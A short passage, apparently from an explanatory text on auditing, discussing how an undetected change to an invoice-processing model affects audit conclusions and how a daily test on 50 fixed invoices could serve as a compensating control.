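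The company might test the new model in January and find an error rate of only 0.4%. That would support the accuracy of the financial statements, but it wouldn't show that any control would have caught a worse model in October. The company's stronger argument is that real errors partly cancel out, so the likely misstatement may be well below $1.7 million. Another auditor might accept this and classify the failure as a significant deficiency.

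A compensating control would help more. If the company had run its 50 fixed test invoices every morning, a sudden change in the answers could have revealed the new model within a day. The auditor would count this test only if it was sensitive enough to detect a material rise in errors and someone was responsible for acting on the result.
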